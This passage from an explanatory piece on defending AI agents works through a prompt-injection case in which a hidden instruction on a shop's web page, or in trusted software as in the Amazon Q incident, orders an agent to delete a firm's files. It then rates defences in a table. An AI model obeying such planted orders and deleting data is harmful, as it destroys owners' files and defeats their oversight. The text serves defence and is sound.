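Recovery can't reverse a payment that the bank has already processed or make documents private again after a stranger has read them, so only the earlier defences help against those harms.

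### An order to delete every file

An order to delete all of a firm's files shows how the defences work together. Suppose the owner asks the agent to compare printer prices, and one shop's web page contains a hidden instruction for any AI agent to erase the disk.

A well-trained model would probably ignore the text, which comes from a tool result and has nothing to do with printers. If the model did follow it, an agent built like CaMeL would still have no deletion step in its plan. An ordinary agent might go ahead, but one that only compares prices doesn't need permission to delete anything outside its own working folder. A request to confirm the deletion would also be so strange during a price comparison that even a tired owner might notice it.

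If the same order comes from software the owner trusts, as in the Amazon Q incident, ranking instructions by their source no longer helps, because the order arrives as the owner's own request. CaMeL would not help either, since its planner would receive the order as the request and write a plan to delete the files.

The model might still refuse such a destructive request, but people sometimes want to wipe a disk, so a developer can't train it to refuse every time. Anthropic's September card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in its agent tests. Confirmations would help only if the software couldn't turn them off.

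| Defence | Order in a web page | Order from trusted software |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking instructions by source | Usually works | Fails, though the model may refuse for another reason |
| Planning before reading outside text | Works | Fails, because the order becomes the plan |
| Confirming deletions | Works if the owner reads the request | Works only if the software can't approve or disable it |
| Narrow permissions for the agent | Protect everything outside its reach | Protect against the agent, but not against the software itself |
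| Separate backups | Work | Work if the software can't reach them |

Restricting the agent alone would not protect the files, because software with the owner's full access can delete them without an agent. The owner would also have to restrict the software, for example by running the code editor and the agent together in a sandbox that contains only the current project.

Backups protect against both orders only if the computer holds no login that can erase them, such as the cloud logins the Amazon instruction targeted.
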